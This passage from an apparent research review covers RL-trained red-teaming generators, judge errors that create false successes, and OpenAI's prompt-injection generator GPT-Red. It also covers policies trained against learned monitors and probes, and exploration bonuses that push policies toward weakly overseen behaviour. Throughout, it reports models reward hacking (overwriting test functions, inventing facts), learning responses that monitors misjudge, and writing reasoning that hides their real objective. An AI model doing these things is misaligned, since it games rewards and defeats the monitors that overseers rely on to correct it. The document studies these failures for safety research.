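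Later work has had mixed results with diversity rewards. Zheng and colleagues compared five methods using the same training algorithm. A method that set firm limits, for example on how much gibberish the generator could write, did better than the 2024 method, which adds all its terms into one weighted sum. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an extra diversity reward sometimes made the attacks more varied and more successful on new goals, but it also made training unstable, and some runs collapsed. *AutoPI* (2026) cites an earlier study, RL-Hammer, which found that generators tend to hack diversity objectives too, meaning that they can satisfy a measure such as a similarity score without doing what the designers wanted.

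*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a diversity reward only to attacks that exceed a threshold for effectiveness, so a generator can't earn it with prompts that are merely unusual. But because the judge measures effectiveness, an attack that it wrongly rates as effective can earn the diversity reward as well.

### False successes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures how often judges are wrong about red-teaming results. The researchers attacked four open-weight models in several ways, used one judge to select replies that seemed harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these replies harmful, which is about 22%. (The percentages printed beside the counts are the wrong way round.)

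The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of which people had labeled harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful didn't help much, because the judges' scores hardly separated the two groups. The test used only replies that another judge had already flagged. This leaves out the many plain refusals that are easy to classify, but it covers the replies that earn a generator its reward.

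False successes also changed which attack seemed best. One method makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and keeps a reply that a judge flags, so even a judge that rarely makes mistakes will eventually flag a harmless reply. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were actually harmful.

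More optimisation didn't reliably produce more harm. For several attacks, human raters found the replies roughly as harmful in late attempts as in early ones, with little change in between. These attacks search for a prompt against a fixed target without training a generator by reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a trained generator would learn to exploit a judge.

Adding judges offers limited protection, because for some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If one flagged reply in five is a real failure and the mistakes are independent, ten flagged replies will include at least one real failure 89% of the time. But mistakes about the same request are probably not independent, so the true figure would be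 lower.

### Protecting the reward

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) examine where false successes come from in a working system. At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, they train a generator to attack financial-services language models protected by guardrails, which filter inputs and outputs. In each round, the generator writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. A scorer gives every reply a compliance score $c$ between 0 and 1, and the generator's reward is $1-c$.

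In early evaluations, manual checks showed that rewarded successes could outnumber confirmed ones. Some possible causes are unrelated to how the judge scores a reply. For example, a filter may be offline or may let everything through when it crashes. The researchers therefore make the scoring fail closed, so an empty reply or an unreadable score counts as full compliance and earns nothing. The program then removes that attempt from the training data, because the generator learns by comparing attacks on the same goal. If the attempt stayed in with a reward of zero, a software fault would teach the generator to avoid an attack that might have worked.

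Another check tests whether the attack is valid. In one task, the generator has to include a given piece of personal information in a text without a detector noticing it. If the generator leaves the information out, the detector correctly finds nothing, which looks like a successful attack. The generator therefore gets no credit unless the text contains the exact information. This is hard to check because the test can reject valid attempts if it is too strict or reward invalid ones if it is too loose. On 800 examples from the generator, a system that converts the text to an image, reads it back and looks for a match had a balanced accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 96.8% for the language model Opus 4.8 and 97.3% for Jev, a model specialised in yes-or-no decisions.

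The last check tests whether a reply achieved the intended goal or merely did something else wrong. Liu and colleagues searched the records of their usual judge, Opus 4.8, for attacks it had marked as successful even though its own explanation suggested that the reply didn't match the goal. One of the researchers reviewed 274 of these by hand and confirmed that none had achieved its goal. Jev rejected 223 of the 274, or 81%. In a general sample of past attacks, Jev rejected only about a third of the successes that Opus had recorded, so general strictness alone probably doesn't explain its higher rejection rate on the false ones.

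The 274 cases show that a strong judge can credit false successes, but not how common false successes are, because the researchers selected cases with signs of error. The paper also shows that it is risky to evaluate a new judge by its agreement with an old one. Training a small model, Laya, on Opus's labels raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%, but a model that agreed with Opus perfectly would credit all the same false successes. Liu and colleagues tested the replacement judges only on recorded attacks, so the effect of using them during training is unknown. They also note that a judge's error is not in itself evidence that the generator has learned to exploit it.

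Varying the scoring may reduce reward hacking. A team at NVIDIA trained the general-purpose generator with a separate scoring guide for each goal and found few signs of reward hacking. Their earlier experiments, which used one goal and one fixed detector, produced more of it, along with simpler attacks. On new goals, tested with detectors that weren't used in training, the general-purpose generator succeeded 29.4% of the time, up from 20.9% before training. On familiar goals, where a language model did the scoring, its success rate rose from 33.9% to 85%. The new goals may have been harder, so comparing the two gains doesn't show how much of the larger one came from fitting attacks to the language model's scoring.

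*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) also uses a different judge for testing and adds a human evaluation, which mostly agreed with the automated scores. The human evaluation is stronger evidence because the two judges may share mistakes.

### Retraining the target

If developers retrain the target on the attacks found, those attacks stop working and the generator has to find new ones. The target's weaknesses then behave like reducible error in a world model. *Active Attacks* (2025) periodically fine-tunes the target on the collected prompts. In a cross-attack test against the previous best method, it raised the success rate from 0.07% to 31.28%, with about 6% more computation. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. Its attacks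 stayed varied, while those of a generator trained alone converged on a few themes.

Two studies from 2026 found that retraining the target doesn't always prevent this collapse. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a generator and training a target. They rewarded the target both for resisting attacks and for answering harmless requests, so it couldn't succeed by refusing everything. Language-model judges scored both sides, and the researchers added fixed rules against known ways of cheating. For example, the generator earned no score for its prompt if it answered the harmful request itself instead of writing an attack. The target earned nothing if it switched to a different alphabet when answering an English request, which would have been an easy way to evade the scorer.

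The table shows how often attacks from four public collections succeeded against the target. The last column shows how often the target answered harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones. AdvGame is an earlier method that also trains both the attacker and the target but uses a different learning algorithm.

| Target | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do-Anything-Now | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
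|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% |
| Trained with a 7-billion-parameter generator | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| Trained with a 14-billion-parameter generator | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% |
| AdvGame, with a 7-billion-parameter generator | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% |

Training against the stronger generator made the target safer on all four collections, but the target also answered fewer of the harmless requests. It remained weakest on the Do-Anything-Now collection, whose attacks differed from those in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this is because their generator had settled on a narrow set of attacks. AdvGame's lower figures show that training both sides together doesn't have to cause this weakness.

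The researchers tried two methods of keeping the generator's word choice more random. One increased the variety of attacks slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. The entropy bonus in 2024 had the same limitation, because a generator can vary its wording while still using the same strategy.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of variety more closely. The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter generator and a smaller target. Each of its 12 rounds updated the generator twice and then retrained the target on the successful attacks. For each harmful request $b$, let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance in meaning between pairs of attacks after $u$ updates. The share of variety that remains is

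$$\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)} .$$

Variety ended the three runs at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 times its starting value, while the success rate of a single attack on the original target rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. In two of the runs, variety first increased, reaching 1.66 times its starting value in one, so a short experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion. Part of the later decline came from attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to be closer together on this measure of variety. When attacks of similar length were compared, variety ended at 0.68 to 0.72 times its starting value.

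Retraining the target didn't prevent the collapse in this set-up, but Tava didn't run a version with a frozen target, so we can't tell whether retraining slowed it. The same classifier provided the generator's reward and measured its success, and it was one of the four judges that did poorly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so some of the rise in success could be judge error. Tava acknowledges that the way the classifier scored attacks may have influenced which kinds became common.

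### GPT-Red

The largest published attempt to use this pressure to make models more robust is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026). The paper describes a generator trained with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its production models. The generator mainly produces prompt injections, which are instructions placed in an AI system's input that conflict with what its developer or user wants. They may appear in a web page or an email that the system reads while doing a task.

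GPT-Red and a varied set of defenders train at the same time. In each trial, the program picks a task, a defender, a harmful goal and one place where GPT-Red may insert text. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. The program then checks whether a realistic attacker could have carried out the attack. If not, GPT-Red gets a reward of 0. Otherwise, the program inserts the attack and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack achieves its goal, while the defender earns reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

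In early experiments with a single defender, the generator often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, reduced this collapse because no single approach worked on all of them. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one often failed against others, which suggests that the generator had adapted to each. Generators trained without updating the defender collapsed more often and did worse against defenders not used in training. This may help explain the results of Bullwinkel and colleagues and of Tava, who each trained against one target, although the studies also differ in scale and many other ways.

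A controlled experiment provides the clearest evidence that the defenders benefit. Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against a fixed generator, a fixed generator that could test its drafts, or a generator that kept learning. Defenders trained against the generator that kept learning became robust fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests.

GPT-Red also did well outside its training. It succeeded more often than human red-teamers on scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. It also beat GPT-5.5 on those scenarios, even when GPT-5.5 had the same ability to test drafts. It achieved all three of its assigned goals against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Wallace and colleagues caution that it isn't better than people in every way, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't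 consider.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, a production model. In one test, the researchers trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It resisted more than half of the attacks, and up to 89%, on these and on other held-out datasets and types of task. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on it in the competition scenarios succeeded. It also resisted every human-written attack from the competition. The grader had counted one of these as a success, but an inspection showed that this was an error. On one difficult category of attack, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

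These gains are large, but training against GPT-Red is not the only difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red wrote the attacks in many of the tests. The human-written attacks are a more independent check, although they predate GPT-5.6 and nobody adapted them to it. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

The judge remains a weak point even in this system. In some tasks, a program checks whether the defender broke a precise rule. The researchers found that their generators commonly exploited ambiguous cases, in which the program recorded a failure for what could be a reasonable answer. Harmful text is harder to score. When an attack tries to obtain it, the reward depends on how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer, according to a scoring guide. Wallace and colleagues added two filters against reward hacking for these attacks. One rejects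 attacks that already contain the harmful content, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the reply, and the other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation. GPT-Red has had less training on this kind of attack than on prompt injections, so its results provide the least evidence about the setting where false successes are hardest to rule out.

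## What happens when a policy is trained against a learned monitor?

When a policy is trained against a monitor, each flag lowers its reward, so a hack the monitor misses still earns the full reward. The policy therefore gains when the monitor flags too little, even though nobody intended to reward the monitor's mistakes. A red-teaming generator, by contrast, gains when a judge flags too much.

Wong and colleagues studied this in November 2026 with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model. They built three environments, each with a known loophole, and trained ten runs per condition. In the programming environment, where the model can overwrite the function that tests its code, every run without a monitor learned to hack. They then tried two kinds of monitor. One was a probe trained on general examples of deception, and the other was a much larger language model acting as a judge,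 with a prompt that explained the scoring but didn't name the loophole. With either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

### When a hack pays despite the monitor

The earlier calculation for this environment, with 3 for passing the tests and 3 subtracted for a flag, left out the 0.5 for code that compiles. It also left out false alarms, which make honest work less rewarding. With $m$ again as the miss rate, let $f$ be the share of honest responses that the monitor wrongly flags, and $p$ the chance that an honest attempt passes the tests. The expected rewards are

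$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 3(1-m), \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3p - 3f .$$

The hack earns more whenever $m + f > p$.

Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time on both hacks and honest attempts, and the model solves 35% of the problems honestly. The average reward is $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$ for a hack and $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$ for an honest attempt. The honest attempt has the higher average reward even though the monitor misses one hack in ten. If the monitor is right only 70% of the time, hacking has the higher average reward, at 1.4 compared with 0.65 for an honest attempt.

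The same calculation shows that some of the failures in the programming environment didn't require the policy to adapt. On a collection of responses from earlier runs, the deception probe missed 49% of the hacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other responses. At those rates, hacking had a higher expected reward from the start. The judge missed 33% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the other responses, which makes the expected rewards for hacking and not hacking almost equal, so even a small loss of accuracy during training would favour hacking.

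### Random and patterned errors

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of a monitor's particular weaknesses. They took the correct label for each response and added random errors, so that the simulated monitors were right 70% or 90% of the time. These monitors matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Accuracy alone can't explain this, since the probe was right on 76% of the test responses and the judge on 86%.

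Random errors have no pattern for the policy to learn. Suppose two monitors score the same in a test before training, each missing 10% of hacks. The first misses at random, so every hack earns 0.8 on average however the policy writes it, and honest work, which earns 1.25, remains the better choice. The second always misses one rare kind of hack, which makes up 5% of all hacks, and misses about 5% of the rest. The ordinary hacks now earn about 0.66, but the rare kind earns 3.5. Training makes the rare kind more common, which raises the monitor's miss rate from 10% towards 100%.

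The policy in these experiments never receives a description of the monitor. It only has to produce, by chance, a response of a kind the monitor misjudges, and the reward then makes such responses more likely.

The real monitors did lose accuracy in this way. In three runs against the main judge, its accuracy on hacks fell by 43%. Three other judges, which had played no part in the training, scored the same responses, and their accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. These figures have wide intervals, but they suggest that a policy trained against one judge can learn to produce responses that other companies' judges also score less accurately.

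### Better probes and stronger judges

Wong and colleagues had more success with a probe trained on responses from the programming environment itself. It classified 93.5% of test responses correctly. But training it required examples from three runs that had already learned to hack, so the developers had to know about the loophole and let the model exploit it first. Getting such examples would probably take too much computation in most production training. The probe's readings also shifted during some runs that never hacked, so the policy was still adapting to the probe.

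More capable judges also held up better during training, although tests beforehand did not predict this. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 had almost the same accuracy on the test set (85.7% and 85.2%) and caught the same share of hacks. But the policy solved 19.4% of new problems after training against GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. It had solved about 20% before training, so training against GLM 5.1 preserved its ability without improving it. Letting the two judges reason before scoring helped one and made the other worse.

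Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, compared monitors on finished work, without training a policy against them. A small agent matched orders with delivery records and could see and inflate a completion score. The hard part for a monitor was telling manipulation from honest mistakes that also left the score too high. AUC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen exploit gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest failure, where 0.5 is guessing. In the main test, a monitor with eight billion parameters reached 0.64 and a more capable one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached 0.80. The 0.80 comes from only 14 exploit episodes and has a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.93.

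Rewriting the small monitor's instructions mostly traded missed exploits for false alarms. One version caught 4 of the 14 exploits and flagged none of the 35 honest failures, while another caught 13 and flagged 20. Gemini caught 9 and flagged one honest failure. A simple program with two rules did better than any of them, catching all 14 with one false alarm, because its rules described exactly the two types of exploit involved.

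Kezendirane then tested 25 cases of an exploit that neither the rules nor any prompt mentioned. Gemini flagged none, even when its prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. It usually described the agent's action correctly but classified the episode as unfinished work. The small monitor flagged all 25, and when given the full record of actions, it flagged none of 25 honest cases that looked similar. But its explanations described things that had not happened, so a person checking them would have had reason to dismiss the flags.

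The stronger monitor's average accuracy would do little to prevent such an exploit during training, because $m$ equals 1 for that one kind of hack and the policy is never penalized for it. An experiment on finished episodes can't show whether a policy would find the exploit.

### How hard should the monitor push?

A penalty that is too small fails even if the monitor is perfect. If each flag subtracts 1.5 instead of 3, a hack that the monitor always catches still earns 2.0, while an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns 1.55. Wong and colleagues found that light or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking, and that the policy learned to hack without first learning to avoid the monitor.

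They measured the monitor's influence as the size of its penalty relative to the rest of the reward,

$$\text{dominance} = \operatorname{avg}\left(\frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}\right),$$

averaged over the first 20 training steps, before hacking appeared. Runs with higher dominance hacked less (a correlation of −0.65). But higher dominance also went with a larger shift in the probe's readings, though this link was much weaker (0.24 in size). With the largest penalty, scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed and the model stopped giving correct answers. A strong monitor signal can thus suppress the hack and at the same time make the monitor's reading the main thing that the policy learns to improve.

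Screening, the gentlest intervention, drops flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. Flagged responses get no score, so the policy gets no direct reward for turning one into an unflagged response. Screening brought no benefit with judges. With probes, it prevented the shift in readings entirely, although some runs still hacked by other means.

Screening also failed in four of ten runs when the labels were perfect. The developers had defined the unwanted behaviour too narrowly, labelling only successful hacks in which the model had not also solved the problem. Closely related responses therefore stayed in the training data and became more common, and full hacking followed. Unlike a penalty, screening never teaches the policy that the behaviour it removes is bad.

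### Easier problems

Making the training problems easier can reduce hacking without any change to the monitor. Wong and colleagues made three training sets of equal size, on which the model initially solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the problems. Without a monitor, the model hacked in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Doubling the length of training barely changed the hacking rate, so the easier problems had not just delayed hacking.

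Hacking has less of an advantage when a model often succeeds honestly. At a success rate of 20%, an unmonitored hack earns 2.4 more than an average honest attempt, but at 49% it earns only about 1.5 more. A higher $p$ also makes the condition $m + f > p$ harder to meet, so the policy can stay honest under a less accurate monitor. Developers can't always raise the success rate when they want a model to learn difficult tasks, though they can start with easier ones.

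### Medical advice and biographies

The other two environments tested whether these lessons carried over. In the medical one, half of the patients' questions suggest a wrong diagnosis, and the model receives partial credit for agreeing with it. In the other, the model writes short biographies and learns to invent facts because the reward gives double weight to detail. Unmonitored training raised the average detail score from 0.30 to 0.96 and lowered the correctness score from 0.23 to 0.11.

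The improved monitors combined a lower flagging threshold and easier problems with either screening (for the probe) or a more capable judge. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of reward hacking compared with unmonitored training.

| Environment | Original probe | Improved probe | Original judge | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | No reduction | −22.4 | Some reduction | −23.2 |
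| Biographies | No reduction | −9 | No reduction | −86.2 |

Both improved monitors brought the medical model back to the rate seen in training without the loophole, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The probe did so only with many false alarms. On test data, its new threshold raised the share of hacks caught from 18% to 75%, but also raised the share of other responses flagged from 10% to 48%. Under screening, those false alarms reduce the amount of training data but do not penalise honest answers.

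The biography results are more mixed. The improved judge suppressed the hacking, but the correctness score reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 when the reward had no extra weight on detail. The probe caught 68% of hacks in its test data, but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. Easier problems and screening had helped elsewhere but slightly worsened its results here.

These results come from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers built and could label exactly. A production system may contain several loopholes that nobody has identified, which would make it harder to choose a threshold or tell whether an intervention worked.

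### What does a low reading show?

In one run in the programming environment, the probe became worse at detecting hacks even though the model never hacked during training. The probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of responses, all of them false alarms. By the end of training it correctly flagged almost nothing, so the run looked like a success. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a fixed set of problems with known hacks, the share it detected had dropped from 89% to 48%.

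A learned monitor's false alarms reduce an honest policy's reward, so the policy gains by lowering the monitor's reading even if it isn't hacking. The reading can then become a less reliable sign of any hack that appears later.

In terms of probability, a low reading changes the odds that a policy is behaving well by a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid \text{low})}{P(\text{hacking}\mid \text{low})} = \frac{P(\text{low}\mid \text{good})}{P(\text{low}\mid \text{hacking})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{hacking})} .$$

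If 95% of well-behaved policies and 10% of hacking ones get low readings from the monitor, a low reading multiplies the odds that a policy is well-behaved by 9.5. Training against the monitor pushes readings down in both groups. Once hacking policies get low readings as often as well-behaved ones, that factor is 1 and the reading provides no evidence.

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, observed almost exactly this. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems with one visible test and further hidden tests, and counted a response as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. Two of their monitors estimated how early in its written reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because in this environment the usual hack was available from the start. The program stops the reasoning at a chosen point, has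 the model answer immediately $N$ times, and calculates the share $c_j$ of answers that match the final one. One monitor combines five such points into a weighted average,

$$\psi = \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j\, c_j ,$$

and the other uses a single early point. The third monitor was an activation probe. All three had passed the same test before training, with AUCs between 0.73 and 0.78.

| Monitor used in training | Typical reading at the end | Share of responses that hacked, by run |
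|---|---|---|
| Five points in the reasoning | 0 | 15.6%, 93.8%, 88.3% |
| One point in the reasoning | 0 | 93.0%, 13.3%, 9.4% |
| Activation probe | About 0 | 95.3%, 96.9%, 96.1% |
| None | Not applicable | 98.4% |

For each of the first two monitors, the runs differed only in their random seed. The median reading was zero in every run, but the share of responses that hacked ranged from about 10% to more than 90%. The average reading wasn't a reliable guide to hacking either. With the single-point monitor, it was lower in the run with the most hacking than in the two with the least.

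Zhou and Tao point out that their reward made low readings easy to reach. It penalised a response only if the model had settled on its answer earlier than in its other attempts at the same problem, so it acted on timing and not directly on cheating. The probe failed because the researchers had validated it at one position in the text, but the training program read it at another, where its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. A working probe might have done better, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

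Three runs per monitor are enough to show that the same monitor reading can accompany very different behaviour, but too few to estimate how often this happens. The runs with less hacking might also have hacked more if training had continued past 120 steps. In this experiment, only the hidden tests distinguished the two outcomes, so developers who train against a monitor also need to check behaviour with a measure that is never used in the reward.

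### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which gives a monitor more evidence as long as the reasoning reflects what the model goes on to do. As Zhou and Tao recount, Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that penalising suspicious reasoning can remove the visible evidence of misbehaviour faster than the misbehaviour itself. But the Obfuscation Atlas, a large comparison published in 2026, found that policies could become either honest or concealing, depending on the strength of the detector, the size of its penalty and how closely training held the policy to its starting point. Other researchers later found that reasoning can become less informative even when the reward depends only on the final output.

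Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examine that last possibility with no monitor in the reward. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point. They rewarded one model in each pair for doing the stated task and the other for something else, such as exceeding a word limit, preferring one company's answers, or writing code that passes only some of its tests. After training, a separate monitor read each model's reasoning and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

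The models with the faulty reward hacked in 87% of their responses on average, compared with 5% for the others. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. Much of the reasoning still discussed the task as stated, while the output exploited the faulty reward. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words. A stronger monitor did only slightly better, since it can't find information that the reasoning doesn't contain.

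Here the reward depended only on the output, so the policy gained nothing from the monitor's misses and lost no reward when its reasoning left out the real objective. Pressure to avoid detection therefore can't explain the misses. The reasoning could also be uninformative without a direct conflict between the reward and the instructions. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt but kept the reward for long answers, the reasoning of two of the three models became even less informative.

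They also tested a remedy that doesn't require developers to know the loophole in advance. After a first training run, a language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and describes what the reward seems to favour. A second run starts from the original model and includes this description in the prompt for half the attempts. The model then learns from all the attempts as if the description had not been there, so that it states the objective in its reasoning when given an ordinary prompt.

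This raised the share of hacks that the monitor flagged from 18% to 85%. The monitor also flagged correctly trained models more often, particularly in the task of comparing two companies' answers. The models still hacked in 79% of responses because the second run used the same faulty reward. The method makes the hacking easier to detect, but developers would still have to fix the reward to stop it.

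## When does seeking prediction error lead to weakly overseen behaviour?

In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the monitor had no influence on the reward, yet it missed most of the hacking. An exploration bonus could similarly lead to weakly overseen behaviour without rewarding the policy for escaping notice. The bonus rewards the policy for reaching unfamiliar situations, where the overseer may also do badly. Whether this happens depends on how strongly the bonus correlates with the overseer's mistakes.

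### A condition for the push

Let $x$ be a situation, such as a room in the maze or a kind of answer. Before the bonus, the policy spends a share $p_0(x)$ of its time there. The bonus in that situation is $b(x)$, and the overseer's miss rate is $m(x)$. Suppose that training with a bonus of strength $h$ changes the shares to

$$p_h(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{h\,b(x)}}{Z(h)}, \qquad Z(h) = \sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{h\,b(x)}.$$

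The average miss rate is then $M(h) = \sum_x p_h(x)\,m(x)$. Taking the logarithm of $p_h(x)$ and differentiating gives $b(x) - Z'(h)/Z(h)$, and the last term is the average bonus $\bar b_h$ under the current shares. Each share therefore changes at the rate $p_h(x)\,(b(x) - \bar b_h)$, and

$$\frac{dM}{dh} = \sum_x p_h(x)\,\big(b(x)-\bar b_h\big)\,m(x) = \mathrm{Cov}_h(b, m).$$

If situations with large bonuses also tend to have high miss rates, the covariance is positive, and a stronger bonus raises the average miss rate. If the two are unrelated, the average stays the same. If the overseer misses less than usual where the bonus is large, a stronger bonus lowers the average.

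The same identity appears in work on learned rewards. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, applies it to a set of hard cases in which human feedback is biased. Optimising a learned score more strongly increases the share of hard cases as long as the score covaries positively with membership of that set. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the identity to relate the true reward to the errors of a fitted one. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives a version for the total change, which in this notation is $M(h) - M(0) = \mathrm{Cov}_0(m,\, p_h/p_0)$.

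This is a simplified model. The exponential formula has the same form as the best policy in RLHF, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that it is exact when a Kullback–Leibler penalty with weight $1/h$ keeps the policy close to its starting shares. The formula fits a language model choosing among whole answers fairly well, but it fits a robot less well because a robot can't spend more time in a distant room without passing through the rooms on the way. The model also holds $b$ and $m$ fixed, while real bonuses often fade and developers sometimes retrain overseers. Finally, $M$ treats misbehaviour as equally common everywhere. If it isn't, the derivation still holds after replacing $m(x)$ with the share of behaviour in $x$ that is both unwanted and missed.

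### A worked example with noise

Consider a constructed case with three kinds of situation.

| Situation | Starting share | Bonus | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Rare | 0.08 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Random noise | 0.02 | 2 | 0.05 |

The overseer does badly only in rare situations. Noise earns the largest bonus because its prediction error never goes away, but the overseer copes with it as well as with familiar situations. The formula gives these results:

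| Bonus strength $h$ | Familiar | Rare | Noise | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 16.0% | 10.9% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 21.2% | 39.2% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 11.2% | 14.8% | 74.1% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 6.7% | 91.3% | 7.3% |

At the start, the covariance is about 0.022, so the average miss rate rises by 2.2 percentage points per unit of $h$. The rare share grows as long as its bonus of 1 is above the average bonus. But the policy spends more and more time on noise, which raises the average bonus above 1 when $h$ is about 1.95. After that, the covariance is negative and the miss rate falls. At $h = 4$, the miss rate is lower than before training, but only because the policy now spends most of its time on noise.

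Policies that seek variety can get stuck on noise, as can policies that seek error. In a three-state example, Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises the variety of the states it visits goes to an uninformative random state and stays there.

Removing the attraction to noise makes the oversight problem in this example worse. Suppose the designers switch to a bonus, such as disagreement among several models, that ignores random outcomes, so that noise earns 0 instead of 2. The average miss rate is then 17.1% at $h = 2$ and 31.7% at $h = 4$, because rare situations now earn the most reward. A bonus that works better for exploration can therefore push the policy more strongly towards weakly overseen behaviour, at least until the rare situations become familiar.

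### Why the overseer might fail in the same places

Shared training data is the most obvious reason to expect a positive covariance. If a company trains both the bonus's predictor and the monitor on ordinary behaviour, both will lack examples of the same unusual behaviour.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, provide evidence that a monitor's skill depends heavily on what it was trained on. Their benchmark contains 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same task. They trained a small monitor, Qwen3-4B, on programs with and without security flaws. On new programs of that kind, its miss rate fell from 59% to 0%, with false alarms on 3% of harmless programs. On programs that exploited loopholes in the task, a kind of misbehaviour absent from this training, its miss rate rose to 86%. A monitor trained on a much broader set of about 154,000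 examples still missed 70% of the loophole cases, compared with 49% for the original model.

Unfamiliarity can also make a monitor too suspicious. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model on cases of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it missed little misbehaviour in almost every category, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses. That monitor would flag a policy more often if the policy moved into unfamiliar behaviour. Lack of data predicts that a monitor will make errors, but not whether they will be misses or false alarms. The benchmark also compares categories of misbehaviour and doesn't measure how large an exploration bonus each example would earn for unfamiliarity, so it supports only the part of the argument about the overseer.

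High prediction error could match weak oversight more closely if the bonus is computed from the overseer's own internal features. Such a bonus is large where those features take unusual values, and the overseer has to base its verdict on the same values. This fits the experiments by Yu and colleagues, in which the judge's own features indicated its mistakes better than a random network did.

### Curiosity in hazardous environments

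Dangerous situations may also combine large bonuses with weak oversight. The agents that Burda and colleagues trained with RND kept returning to dangerous objects, possibly because dangerous situations stay unfamiliar. An overseer's developers may also have few examples of such situations, because they don't want to cause accidents to collect data.

Mantiuk and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on curiosity among hazards. Besides the simple agent that slipped from ice into lava, they trained one that learned a world model from images over a million steps, and the results were similar but less distinct. An agent rewarded only for control explored its starting corner but never got through the narrow exit between the walls and the lava, while the curious agents did. Adding the reward for control to the reward for information still improved the balance between discoveries and deaths, but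 by less than for the simple agent.

In a separate grid with randomly moving walls and no hazards, the information-seeking agent watched the walls and seldom reached the goal. Its reward measured how much each new image changed the world model's estimate of the situation, and the random movement kept changing that estimate. The same kind of curiosity could therefore lead an agent into lava or keep it in a harmless corner, depending on the surroundings. In the grid with lava, the researchers had placed the ice next to the lava, so the link between unpredictability and danger was part of the design, and the result doesn't show how often the two occur together elsewhere.

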